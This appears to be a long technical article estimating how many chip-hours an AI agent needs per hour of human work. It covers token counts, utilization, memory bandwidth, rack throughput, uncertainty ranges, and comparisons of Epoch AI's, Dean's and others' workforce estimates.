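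Suppose an agent completes ten one-hour tasks for $1 each and one four-hour task for $12, and has a horizon of 1.6 hours overall. If it reaches that horizon only by completing the four-hour task, the spending limit per task must be at least $12, and Ord's method gives an hourly cost of $12 ÷ 1.6 = $7.50. But the agent spent $22 on 14 hours of completed work, or $1.57 an hour. According to the reply, Ord's method overstated hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. GPT-5 needed a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon of one to two hours, although its successful runs on tasks of that length had a median cost of $1.29.

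The numerator of T should be what agents actually spend, so the reply is closer to the procedure at the start of this section. Ord's curves are more useful for estimating how much more a company must be willing to spend for an agent to complete tasks that are still beyond it. The reply's breakdown of GPT-5's results suggests that most of the improvement from raising the spending limit above $10 came from tasks of 4 to 16 hours.

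### Selection effects in the successful runs

The 3% figure probably understates the cost of ordinary work. The reply concedes that models may succeed mainly on the tasks that are cheapest for them at any given length, and this selection gets stronger as tasks get longer and successes rarer. The figure doesn't rise with task length, but that is weak evidence that a typical long task costs no more per hour than a short one, because the long tasks that would have cost the most may be among the failures.

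Including failed runs raised the median cost for OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3, and left most other models' medians largely unchanged. But a median over all runs still doesn't add the cost of failures to the cost of each success, as the estimate of T must. At a 50% success rate, adding it would raise the cost of an accepted result from 3% of the cost of human labour to 6%, or to 12% if failures cost three times as much as successes. These figures are still far below the cost of a person, so the adjustment doesn't support Ord's claim that some models cost nearly as much as people, but it does raise the compute per human-hour two- to fourfold.

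The reply's other caveats affect the level more than the trend. METR used different scaffolds for different models and aimed for each model's best performance, not the lowest cost, so some tasks might take fewer tokens with a scaffold designed to save them. Models may also have an advantage on tasks that resemble their training data. The cost figures rest on the assumption that about half of each run's tokens were input and half were output.

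T can also change while the ratio of AI cost to human cost stays the same, because prices per token change. Nishball and colleagues note that Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, but $5 and $25 for Opus 4.5. If both models cost 3% as much as a person on the same kinds of task, Opus 4.5 used three times as many tokens. The FLOP could have risen or fallen, since the lower price doesn't necessarily mean that Opus 4.5 is a smaller model.

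Epoch AI separately objects that the models Ord compared were all among the best available when they came out, and that the price of a given level of ability falls quickly afterward. For example, developers can train a smaller model on a larger one's reasoning so that it does the same work with less computation per token. Even if each new record costs more per hour than the last, last year's record may now be cheap to match. An estimate for a future year should therefore be based on how much compute the work will take with that year's models.

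Ord and the reply may both be right about different parts of the curve. On tasks well within its abilities, a model could use tokens roughly in proportion to the length of the task. Near the limit of its abilities, it would use many more tokens for each additional hour of task length. If a model costs ten times as much per task as its predecessor, its cost per human-hour is unchanged if its tasks are ten times as long, but ten times as high if the tasks are the same.

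This suggests choosing T according to the length of the jobs. For tasks much shorter than a model's 50% horizon, a constant T from measured runs is a fair approximation. For tasks at the horizon, failed runs alone may double T or more. For longer tasks, multiplying the T from one-hour tasks by 40 to estimate the tokens for a week's project is safe only if someone can divide the project into short pieces. The tokens needed to plan those pieces and fit them together also belong in the total.

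## Turning FLOP into chips and running workers

The worker counts so far assumed 10^18 FLOP/s of useful arithmetic. A chip's rated FLOP/s is the most it could do if its circuits never waited for data, and chips running language models do much less. Utilization is a chip's useful FLOP/s divided by its rated FLOP/s. Dividing rated FLOP/s by the FLOP per worker assumes 100% utilization, so it overestimates the number of workers.

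Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips, is rated at 720×10^15 FLOP/s. Kimi K2.6 needs 64 billion FLOP per token for its weights. If it uses 100,000 to 1 million fresh tokens per human-hour, one rack at its rated speed could run 40,000 to 405,000 workers at human pace. For agents with long histories, a realistic figure is about a twentieth of that.

Forecasters often correct for this with a single percentage. Dean assumes 40% utilization when projecting the compute of the leading AI company, 30% for its yearly budget, and 10% for serving customers, because he expects their requests to be hard to process together.

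### The number format behind the rating

A chip's rated speed roughly doubles each time the number of bits used to store each number halves. The GB200 rack is rated at 720×10^15 FLOP per second for 4-bit numbers, 360×10^15 for 8-bit numbers and 180×10^15 for 16-bit numbers.

This makes it easy to miscount chips. An H100, the usual unit for comparing hardware, is rated at about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits. The rack equals 180 H100s when both are rated at 16 bits, but dividing the rack's 4-bit rating by the H100's 16-bit rating gives 720. Dean avoids this by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits, so the result stays the same when the format changes.

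Utilization also depends on which number format's rating it is measured against. A rack that performs 10^17 useful FLOP/s has a utilization of 56% against its 16-bit rating and 14% against its 4-bit rating. Many models mix formats. In Epoch AI's calculation for K2.6, the chips multiply by the weights at 4 bits but compute attention at 8 bits, so attention takes twice as long per FLOP.

### Why decode waits for memory

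A chip has to fetch each weight from memory before it can use it. The GB200 rack can read 576 terabytes a second. At 4-bit precision, it can perform 1,250 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte, so it has to do about that many operations with each byte to keep its arithmetic circuits busy.

Arithmetic usually limits the speed of prefill, because the chips can use each weight for thousands of input tokens after fetching it.

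In decode, each 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and requires two FLOP per user at each step, which is 4 FLOP per byte. A rack serving a single user would therefore use about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. Other hardware has this imbalance too. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from a venture capital firm, puts decode with few users at one or two FLOP per byte, on chips built for 200 to 300.

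The main remedy is **batching**, where the rack generates the next token for many users at once and reads the weights once for all of them. A mixture-of-experts model needs especially large batches, because different users' tokens need different experts. With a few hundred users, the rack has to read nearly all of K2.6's trillion weights (500 gigabytes) at every step, although each token uses only 32 billion of them. This takes 0.87 milliseconds, in which time the chips could do the arithmetic with the weights for almost 10,000 tokens.

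Batching doesn't reduce the traffic from the KV cache, because each user has a separate cache, which the rack has to read again for every token it generates for that user. K2.6's cache takes up about 0.3 gigabytes per user at 8,500 tokens of context and 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000. At the longer length, the caches of 111 users hold as much data as all the model's weights.

**Speculative decoding** produces more tokens each time the chips read the weights and caches. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one forward pass, keeping those before the first mismatch with its own predictions. The chips do extra arithmetic for the rejected guesses. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding triples decode speed at a fixed batch size. Total output rises by a factor of only 1.6 to 2, because prefill gets no faster, and there is no gain once arithmetic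 is the limit.

### Epoch AI's model of one rack

In May 2026 Epoch AI combined these effects to estimate how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce with K2.6. Its basic request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Epoch calculated how long the rack needs for arithmetic and how long it needs to move data, then used the longer time. This is reasonable because the chips can do both at once. For example, while data for decode is loading from memory, idle circuits can start on the next users' prefill, a technique called chunked prefill.

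For B users, before any allowance for real-world losses:

- arithmetic: 1.0B ms for prefill + 0.5B ms for decode = 1.5B ms;
- memory: 869 ms for the weights + 0.5B ms for the caches.

The two are equal at about 870 users. The table shows what happens on either side of that number.

| Users | Arithmetic | Memory | Output of the rack, tokens/s | Output per user, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 s | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
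| 870 | 1.31 s | 1.30 s | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 s | 1.87 s | 667,000 | 333 |

Each new user adds to the total output up to 870 users, because more people share each read of the weights. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, and new users only slow everyone down. Epoch AI elsewhere gives 0.3 ms for decode's arithmetic, which would raise the threshold to about 1,090 users. With 25,000 tokens of input, arithmetic becomes the limit at only 130 users, because the longer input requires much more prefill.

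No real rack is this fast, so Epoch AI calibrated the model against 111 test runs from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public collection of hardware tests. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture. In the best fit, the chips achieved 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. The 30% is lower than Epoch AI expected, but it also accounts for the time chips spend sending data to each other, which the model otherwise leaves out.

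Calibration cut the rack's estimated output with speculative decoding from just over 600,000 tokens a second to 400,000. At that rate, the rack also reads 3.2 million input tokens a second. At 64 billion FLOP per token, processing all 3.6 million tokens each second takes 2.3×10^17 FLOP/s, or 32% of the rack's 4-bit rating. Including the compute for attention raises utilization to about 40%.

Epoch AI's figure of 400,000 tokens a second per rack is probably too high for most racks in use. Before calibration, the model behind it overestimated the test runs' speed fivefold on average. The error was smaller in the runs with the highest output, but even the largest of those used far less hardware than a full rack. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* reports that one Nvidia B200 chip running another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on requests of the same length generated 255 tokens a second in total,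 with each user getting 75. Epoch AI's figure comes to about 5,600 per chip, 22 times as much. Three differences would have to explain this very large gap. DeepSeek's model has 50% more active parameters, its users got faster service than the 35 tokens a second that Epoch AI requires, and the chips were not in a 72-chip rack.

### Global capacity and cached input

Epoch AI then scaled the result up to the roughly 48,000 racks of GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which held about 40% of the world's AI computing power:

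| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Global output, tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Output falls 40-fold from the first row to the last. The longest requests have 16 times as much input as the shortest, and attention makes each of their input tokens take about three times as many FLOP on average.

The last row is meant to represent heavy use by agents, but it treats every request as a single turn. For each request, the rack processes all 128,000 tokens from scratch and writes 1,000. Real agents reload most of their history from the KV cache, so the 500 million figure is too low for them.

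Suppose the cache supplies 90% of the input, so the rack processes 12,800 new tokens for every 1,000 it writes, close to the ratio that Zhu and colleagues recorded in developers' sessions. Under Epoch AI's formulas, the arithmetic for each request then takes about 24 milliseconds of the rack's time at 65% efficiency, instead of 110. The rack's output rises from roughly 9,000 tokens a second to 40,000 if speculative decoding keeps memory from becoming the limit. Without it, reading the caches would take 26 milliseconds per request, slightly longer than the arithmetic. If other racks gained as much, the global figure for long requests would be over 2 billion tokens a second.

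The estimate assumes that the caches are still in fast memory when the agents need them. That depends on the chips' memory capacity, which neither FLOP/s nor bandwidth measures. In a test by Quilici and colleagues, Nvidia's B300 chips ran 384 agent sessions at once with 91% of the input already cached in their own memory. B200 chips, which have two thirds as much memory, ran 196 sessions with only 73% cached there, and fetched nearly 20% from slower memory.

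### Human-equivalent hours from one rack

To convert a rack's output to labour, multiply its fresh tokens per second by 3,600 and divide by T. The fresh tokens include new input as well as output, because T counts both. For the 8,000-token requests:

400,000 × 9 × 3,600 ≈ 1.3×10^10 fresh tokens an hour.

If K2.6 needs 100,000 to 1 million fresh tokens per hour of human work, as other models did on software and analyst tasks, the rack does 13,000 to 130,000 hours of human work every hour.

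| Method for one GB200 rack | Output tokens per second | Human-equivalent hours per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Rated FLOP/s ÷ FLOP for the weights | | 40,000 to 405,000 |
| 8,000 tokens of input | 400,000 | 13,000 to 130,000 |
| 128,000 tokens of input, 90% cached | 40,000 | 2,000 to 20,000 |
| 128,000 tokens of input, no cache | 9,000 | 450 to 4,500 |

The third row best matches current agents. In the fourth row, the rack spends most of its time on text it has already processed, so only 13.8 tokens count toward the work for each token written. The second row suits short jobs, such as answering letters, if K2.6 can do them with the same number of tokens per hour of work. At the 255 tokens per chip that SemiAnalysis measured for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the second row's range would fall to about 600 to 6,000.

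In the third row, the rack's utilization is about 33% if the FLOP count includes attention, and 5% if it includes only the weights. An estimate that uses 2 × N × T for agents with long histories therefore needs a utilization of about 5%. Using 30% or 40%, which would be reasonable for a full count of the arithmetic, would overestimate the number of workers by a factor of six to eight.

### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

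The same hardware can run many copies of a model slowly or fewer copies quickly. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack that the benchmarking consortium MLCommons published in November 2026. With 1,536 requests running at once, the rack generated 48,929 tokens a second, or 32 per request. With five requests, each got 161 tokens a second, about five times as many, but the total fell by more than 98%, to 804.

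Smaller increases in speed can also greatly reduce output, depending on the chip. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, raising the speed from 75 to 100 tokens a second per user cut a B200's output from 255 to 117 tokens a second, according to SemiAnalysis. The B300's fell only from 247 to 193. So a forecaster's assumption about worker speed can determine whether the two chips look almost equal or very different.

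In April 2025, Dean worked through this trade-off for the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasting figures for early 2027. He assumed a model with 10 trillion "dense-equivalent" parameters, meaning it takes as much compute to run as a dense model of that size, and 4,000 future chips that each read 720 terabytes a second. At 4 bits, the weights take up 5 terabytes, and each copy's cache 25 gigabytes.

Dean calculates two extremes. A chip that holds the whole model and serves 440 copies must read 5 + 11 = 16 terabytes per step, so each copy gets 720 ÷ 16 = 45 tokens a second. If ten chips share the model and serve just ten copies, each copy gets about 1,350. He expected the company to choose something in between, with 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second. His assumptions give exactly that speed if four chips share each model and serve 300 copies:

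(4 × 720) ÷ (5 + 300 × 0.025) = 230 tokens a second.

| Chips sharing a model | Copies on 4,000 chips | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 million | 45 | 79 million |
| 4 | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million |
| 10 | 4,000 | 1,350 | 5.4 million |

The middle option is five times as fast as the first and loses only 13% of the total output. A further sixfold speedup loses over 90% of the remaining output. Dean estimates that 230 tokens a second is about 20 times human thinking speed. At that speed, the 300,000 copies would do as much thinking as 6 million people, if a model's token is worth as much as a person's. Multiplying by speed is correct here because 300,000 is the number of running copies.

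Dean counts only memory bandwidth, but the chips would also barely have enough arithmetic capacity for a dense model. With 10 trillion parameters, such a model takes 2×10^13 FLOP per token, so 69 million tokens a second take 1.4×10^21 FLOP/s. He estimates that the chips can do as much arithmetic as 400,000 H100s, which is 4×10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits and perhaps 1.6×10^21 at 4 bits. Even at 4 bits, the forecast would require 86% utilization for decode alone. At the 65% utilization that Epoch AI found, each copy would get about 170 tokens a second, and prefill would reduce that further. A mixture-of-experts model would need much less arithmetic and could still reach the forecast 230 tokens a second per copy.

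More chips also can't make a single copy arbitrarily fast, because the layers have to run one after another. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay about an earlier generation of chips, estimates that an efficient matrix multiplication takes at least 100 microseconds. A model that needs 200 of them in a row would take at least 20 milliseconds per token, or at most 50 tokens a second. The Vera Rubin rack reaches 161 tokens a second, so this limit has moved, but spreading a model over more chips still adds communication time.

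The choice between many slow copies and fewer fast ones matters most when each step of a job depends on the one before it. A company could give a thousand separate repairs to a thousand slow copies, but a long proof might need one fast copy. An estimate of total labour should therefore include how fast the copies run.

### Inference capacity is growing faster than FLOP/s

A forecast based on FLOP/s can also get the growth rate wrong. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) reports that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. If the chips could run a million agents at the start of the year, scaling by compute would give 2.6 million at the end instead of 4.6 million. After two years at these rates, the FLOP-based forecast would be too low by a factor of three.

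The comparison uses an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Li (2026) introduced the index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, and Nexithon Technologies reports that the index expresses each chip's performance as a number of GB300s. Newer systems have improved in all three respects, so their performance on agents' work has improved more than their FLOP/s alone would suggest.

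The 4.6-fold growth is also faster than Epoch AI's May model predicts. In that model, compute grows 3.4-fold a year and memory bandwidth 4.1-fold, and the slower of the two determines the long-run growth rate. But the model leaves out communication between chips and the reuse of cached input, both of which matter a lot for agents. A single year's growth may also reflect one unusually good generation of hardware, so assuming 4.6-fold growth every year would be risky.

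### Agents per megawatt

Some tests count how many agents a system can run instead of using FLOP. The benchmark in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) replays recorded sessions of coding agents repairing public software. The sessions last up to 200 turns, and requests average about 27,000 input tokens. The test adds agents until the system can no longer meet a set standard of service. It allows the methods companies use in practice, including cached input and speculative decoding.

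The lowest of the three standards for DeepSeek-V4-Pro requires three quarters of requests to run at 20 tokens a second or faster, and 95% to produce their first token within 10 seconds. The other two require 60 and 180 tokens a second, with shorter waits. The main result is the number of agents per megawatt the chips draw, since electricity often limits how many chips a company can run.

Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives some of the first results:

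| | GB300 rack | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per megawatt | 61,400 | 2,600 |
| Agents per chip | 57.5 | 1.4 |

The GB300 runs 41 times as many agents per chip as the H200, though its rated arithmetic speed is only about 7.5 times as high, even comparing 4-bit numbers on the GB300 with 8-bit numbers on the H200. Some of the difference comes from software setup, because Nvidia tuned the software for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200. Forkast gives a higher figure for the GB300, 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second. The two reports may refer to different standards of service, or to different dates, since Artificial Analysis updates the results as vendors improve their software.

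Wccftech's figure counts only the power used by the chips and their memory. A data centre also has to power processors, networking and cooling. Dean puts a data centre's peak power use at 1,700 watts per chip for the slightly older B200. At that rate, 57.5 agents per chip comes to about 34,000 agents per megawatt, just over half of Wccftech's figure.

An agent in these tests is a running session, not the equivalent of a worker. If it writes 20 tokens a second without stopping and processes 12.5 fresh input tokens for each one, it gets through about 970,000 fresh tokens an hour, which is one to ten human-equivalent hours of work. At 57.5 agents per chip, a GB300 rack would then supply roughly 4,000 to 40,000 human-equivalent hours per hour. That is twice the estimate for K2.6 on a GB200 rack with long histories, which is close given how different the methods are.

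Agents stop writing while they wait for their tools. *TEAS Bench* (2026), from EPCC, a supercomputing centre at the University of Edinburgh, describes a benchmark that reports this waiting time separately from the model's computing time. Benchmarks also differ in what they count as an agent. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* explains that its test counts a session and all its subagents as one agent, so a rack could run fewer "agents" in that test while doing the same amount of work.

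### Choosing what to count

FLOP are the right measure when arithmetic is the limit, as it is for reading long documents or serving short requests in large batches. They are also the only practical basis for a forecast about models and chips that don't exist yet. Such a forecast should include the FLOP used by attention and assume a utilization suited to the context length.

Memory bandwidth is a better measure than FLOP/s when a model writes long outputs, when each copy has to run fast, or when there are too few users to fill a batch. An H200 has the same rated FLOP/s as an H100 but reads memory a third faster, so decode would run faster on the H200.

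Bandwidth can also mislead. By Dean's figures, one of Cerebras's wafer-sized chips reads its memory as fast as 5,800 H100s, but it holds only 44 gigabytes. K2.6's weights alone would fill 12 of these Cerebras chips. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* adds that one FLOP can represent different amounts of work on different chip designs, and that the usual bandwidth figure covers only memory outside the processor.

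If a measurement exists for a similar model on the same hardware, with similar contexts and the same speed per user, it should replace both. It should also be recent, because software can change the result as much as a new chip would. Quilici and colleagues describe a change to the order in which chips handled prefill and decode. It raised output on an agent workload by 141% with no new hardware, but increased the median wait for the first token from 36.5 seconds to 59.

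## A complete estimate and its uncertainty

The inputs derived so far are enough to estimate how much chip time a late-2026 coding agent needs to do an hour of a professional's work. The agent fixes bugs and adds features in existing software, on tasks well within its abilities.

An hour here means an hour of work by a skilled professional who is new to the project and works without AI. METR times most of its tasks in a similar way, but it uses expert estimates or times from quality tests where it has no reliable human times. The ranges below don't include the effect of choosing a different person, which could change the result fourfold, because that choice is a matter of definition.

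The central guess for the number of active parameters is 100 billion, with a range of 50 to 300 billion. Quilici and colleagues think Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 have about as many total parameters as Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters. This is weak support for the central guess, because models with the same total can have very different numbers of active parameters.

In the central case, one attempt at an hour of human work takes 150,000 fresh tokens, close to the figure for GPT-5's successful runs on METR's tasks. The low case is 30,000, similar to Kimi K3's repairs at modest effort, and the high case is 600,000. If the success rate is 90% in the low case, 75% in the central case and 60% in the high case, and failed attempts use as many tokens as successful ones, T is 33,000, 200,000 and 1 million tokens per human-hour, respectively.

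Attention depends on the length of the history. In the DeepSeek runs that Quilici and colleagues describe, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and one in ten had more than 272,000, which implies a mean of about 130,000. Suppose that the average new token has 120,000 tokens before it, that the agent reads 12.5 fresh tokens for each one it writes, and that its attention resembles K3's. Each token of history then adds

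(12.5 × 1.5 million + 5.0 million) ÷ 13.5 ≈ 1.76 million FLOP,

or 211 billion in total, about as much as the weights. Attention therefore doubles the compute in the central case. The low case multiplies it by 1.2, for a model with sparse attention, and the high case by 3, for a large model with full attention in every layer.

Hardware tests give a rough idea of utilization. In SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B200*, a million tokens cost $0.14 when each user gets 50 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of owning and running a B200 at $1.73 an hour, so the chip must process about 3,400 tokens a second. K2.6 needs roughly 81 billion FLOP per token at these context lengths, so the chip performs 2.8×10^14 FLOP/s, or 11% of its 16-bit rating. The fastest configuration processes 16,602 tokens a second and reaches 54%. The estimate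 uses 20% utilization, with a range of 10% to 40%, measured against the H100's 16-bit rating of 10^15 FLOP/s.

The central case is then

- 2 × 10^11 × 200,000 × 2 = 8×10^16 FLOP per human-hour;
- 0.2 × 10^15 × 3,600 = 7.2×10^17 useful FLOP per H100-hour;
- 8×10^16 ÷ 7.2×10^17 ≈ 0.11 H100-hours, or about seven minutes.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 50 billion | 100 billion | 300 billion |
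| Fresh tokens per attempt | 30,000 | 150,000 | 600,000 |
| Success rate | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| Fresh tokens per human-hour (T) | 33,000 | 200,000 | 1 million |
| Multiplier for attention | 1.2 | 2 | 3 |
| FLOP per human-hour | 4×10^15 | 8×10^16 | 1.8×10^18 |
| Utilization | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| H100-equivalent hours per human-hour | 0.003 | 0.11 | 5 |
| Workers at human pace per H100 | 360 | 9 | 0.2 |

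Counting in H100-equivalents can undervalue newer chips. A GB200 rack equals 180 H100s at 16 bits, so it supports about 1,600 workers in the central case. The throughput estimate for K2.6 on the same rack is about 10,000 workers at the same T. K2.6 with a long history needs about as many FLOP per token as the central case, but its estimate uses 4-bit numbers, which quadruple the rack's rated speed, and assumes 33% utilization instead of 20%.

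### Combining the uncertainties

The high case requires 1,800 times as much compute as the low one. That range is too wide to be a realistic interval, because its ends assume that the inputs are all at their best or all at their worst. If the inputs are independent, some will probably be high while others are low.

The formula multiplies its inputs, so the logarithm of the result is the sum of their logarithms. The variances of independent quantities add. Suppose that each range is a 90% interval and each input follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows the usual bell curve. If *r* is the top of an input's range divided by the bottom, the same ratio R for the result follows from

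(ln R)² = (ln r₁)² + (ln r₂)² + (ln r₃)² + …

| Input | Ratio *r* | ln *r* | Squared | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (N) | 6 | 1.79 | 3.2 | 18% |
| Tokens per human-hour (T) | 30 | 3.40 | 11.6 | 66% |
| Attention | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.8 | 5% |
| Utilization | 4 | 1.39 | 1.9 | 11% |
| Result | 66 | 4.19 | 17.5 | 100% |

The 90% interval therefore spans a factor of 66, or about 8 on each side of the central case. It runs from 0.014 H100-hours per human-hour (73 workers per chip) to 0.9 (about one worker per chip).

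T's range is five times as wide as N's, and T contributes 3.6 times as much variance. Learning the model's exact size, N, would shrink the interval from a factor of 66 to a factor of 44. Running the agent on enough jobs to know T within a factor of 3 would instead shrink it from 66 to 15.

The range for T covers only the uncertainty in the average, and individual jobs vary far more. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of 500 software repairs used about 7 million more billed tokens than the cheapest.

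A lognormal distribution fits token counts well. In the DeepSeek runs, Quilici and colleagues report a median output of 413 tokens per request, with 2,200 at the 90th percentile, 3,700 at the 95th and 8,600 at the 99th. One lognormal curve passes very close to all four numbers. Its mean is about 970 tokens, so multiplying the number of requests by the median would underestimate the total output by more than half.

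The same skew affects the final estimate. With an interval this wide, the mean compute per human-hour is about 2.2 times the median, or 0.25 H100-hours, which suggests four workers per chip. But the mean number of workers per chip is also about 2.2 times its median, or 20. Both means are correct, although they aren't reciprocals of each other. The medians are reciprocals, so 0.11 H100-hours per human-hour and nine workers per chip are the same estimate.

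### When inputs move together

The calculation changes if the inputs are correlated. For N and T with correlation ρ, the sum gains a term:

2ρ × ln r_N × ln r_T.

N and T are likely to be negatively correlated when the quality of the work is fixed. A larger model can often do the same job with fewer tokens, so if N is higher than expected, T is probably lower, and the errors partly cancel. With ρ = −0.5, the interval for the whole estimate narrows from a factor of 66 to about 29. Taking N and T from the same model captures this relationship.

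The correlation can also be positive if the uncertainty is about what work the agents will do. Companies may give hard jobs to their largest model and let it reason for longest, so N and T rise together. With ρ = +0.5, the interval widens to a factor of about 129. T and attention are also likely to rise together, because when an agent uses more tokens in one session, each new token has a longer history to attend to. A correlation of 0.5 between those two would widen the interval from a factor of 66 to 94.

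### Epoch AI's seven million workers

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI has a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Most of its steps are easy to reproduce.

Epoch AI put OpenAI's total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalent chips and assumed that 44% of them, or about 480,000, served models. At the H100's 8-bit rating of 2×10^15 FLOP/s, those chips could perform 8.3×10^25 FLOP a day. The assumed utilization was 5% to 30%. Multiplying by 12%, the geometric mean of that range, gives the published estimate of 10^25 FLOP a day.

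Epoch AI then converted FLOP into tokens. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, 10^25 FLOP is enough for 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day, which it rounds to 10 to 100 trillion. It made a second estimate from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and growth since then suggested about 4 billion by September. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens a day, and adding a quarter for customers who use the models through their own software brings the total to 20 trillion. Combined, the two estimates have a median of 19 trillion.

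That median is slightly odd, because the median of a mixture of two probability distributions lies between their medians. The centres here are about 41 trillion for the compute route and 20 trillion for the usage route, so the code behind the estimate presumably uses somewhat lower inputs than the article.

The compute route estimates how many tokens the chips could process, while the second route estimates how many tokens customers wanted. The second route leaves out spare capacity, so it doesn't show how many workers OpenAI could deploy. Using the compute route alone would roughly double the estimated number of workers.

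Finally, Epoch AI divided the 19 trillion tokens by a worker's daily tokens. This gave the 80 million workers based on thinking speed and the 2.4 to 24 million based on METR's task data. The geometric mean of the task-based range is 7.5 million. Mixing in a method that gives 80 million should have raised the median above 7.5 million, but the published median is 7 million. The headline number is therefore, in practice, the task-based estimate. The thinking-speed method mainly affects the top of the interval, which reaches 300 million.

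Epoch AI mixed the methods because the number of tokens needed varies so much from job to job. But to account for that variation, one should average the tokens needed per hour, not the number of workers. If half of the hours of work take 30,000 tokens each and the other half take 300,000, an average eight-hour day takes 1.32 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens cover a day's work by 14 million workers. Calculating the number of workers separately at each rate and averaging the two results gives 44 million, three times too many, because it assigns half of the tokens to each kind of work instead of half of the hours.

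The top of the interval is 750 times the bottom, mostly because T was so poorly known. The ranges for the chip stock, the utilization and N, combined as above, account for a factor of only about 13, so T would have to be uncertain by a factor of more than 400 to produce the full width. If the range for T had come from METR's task data alone, it would have been tenfold, and the interval would have been about 1.3 to 43 million workers.

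### Whether both sides count the same tokens

Epoch AI writes that GPT-5 "generates" the 19 trillion tokens, which could mean that they are all output. If so, the comparison with METR's data would be badly wrong, because METR's totals appear to include input as well. An agent that reads 12.5 fresh input tokens for every token it writes needs only 7,400 to 74,000 output tokens per human-hour, which would raise the number of workers to between 32 million and 320 million.

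OpenAI's chips could not have supported that many. Writing 19 trillion tokens and reading 12.5 times as many would take about 257 trillion forward passes, or 6.3×10^25 FLOP a day, six times the compute budget. Dividing the budget by the FLOP per forward pass gives the total number of tokens the model can process, read or written. The token supply from the compute route therefore matches the demand in METR's data reasonably well if both count fresh tokens.

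The match is worse for the other numbers. It is unclear whether the usage route's 4,000 tokens per message include the earlier conversation. Epoch AI also checks its 19 trillion tokens against the 35 trillion a day that Google reported, but a later Epoch AI article treats Google's counts as very likely including input. At eight input tokens per output token, only about 4 trillion of Google's 35 trillion would be output.

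The figure for FLOP per token also leaves out attention. This matters little for short chats, but the workers in the estimate are agents, which handle longer contexts, and including attention could double the compute they need. That would roughly cancel the gain from using the compute route alone, so with both corrections the estimate would stay close to 7 million.

The central case above gives a similar answer by a different method. At 0.11 H100-hours per human-hour, 480,000 H100s can do the work of 4.3 million people working around the clock, or 13 million working eight hours a day. This figure is higher than 7 million mainly because the central case assumes 200,000 tokens per human-hour, while 19 trillion tokens shared among 7 million workers comes to 340,000 per human-hour.

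### Other published estimates

Some estimates start from money instead of tokens. In *Compute as People*, caseymilkweed concluded that an hour of expert work takes half an hour on an H100. On the tasks METR compared, AI models did 13 hours of human work for about $80, or roughly $6 per hour of human work. Amazon's cloud service charged about twice that for an hour on an H100, so $6 would buy about half an hour.

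The table puts this next to the other estimates. For caseymilkweed the FLOP assume 20% utilization, since the original gives only chip time.

| Estimate | FLOP per token | Tokens per human-hour | FLOP per human-hour | H100-hours per human-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's spreadsheet (2023) | 10^12 | 36,000 | 3.6×10^16 | |
| Central case above | 4×10^11 | 200,000 | 8×10^16 | 0.11 |
| Epoch AI, 7 million workers | 5.3×10^11 | 340,000 | 1.8×10^17 | 0.21 |
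| caseymilkweed | | | 3.6×10^17 | 0.5 |
| Dean, for early 2027 | 2×10^13 | 41,000 | 8.3×10^17 | 0.07 |

All five totals are below the brain-based figure of 3.6×10^18 FLOP, and the largest is 23 times the smallest. The highest totals are similar despite large disagreements about the inputs.

Davidson assumed a much larger model than the central case does, but one that needs only about as many tokens as a person thinks. The central case uses about 40% as many FLOP per token, even including attention, but 5.6 times as many tokens, so its total is 2.2 times as high.

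Epoch AI's figure is also 2.2 times the central case, but for different reasons. It is based on 1.3 times as many FLOP per token and 1.7 times as many tokens per human-hour.

Dean's forecast for the *AI 2027* scenario combines human thinking speed with a model of 10 trillion parameters. Each token takes 50 times as many FLOP as in the central case, but each human-hour takes a fifth as many tokens, so a human-hour takes about ten times as many FLOP. His estimate of chip time is still lower, at 0.07 H100-hours, because he calculates it from memory bandwidth and the result would require the chips to run close to their 4-bit rating. Dean expects the model to shrink to 2 trillion parameters by the end of 2027, which would cut the FLOP per human-hour to a fifth.

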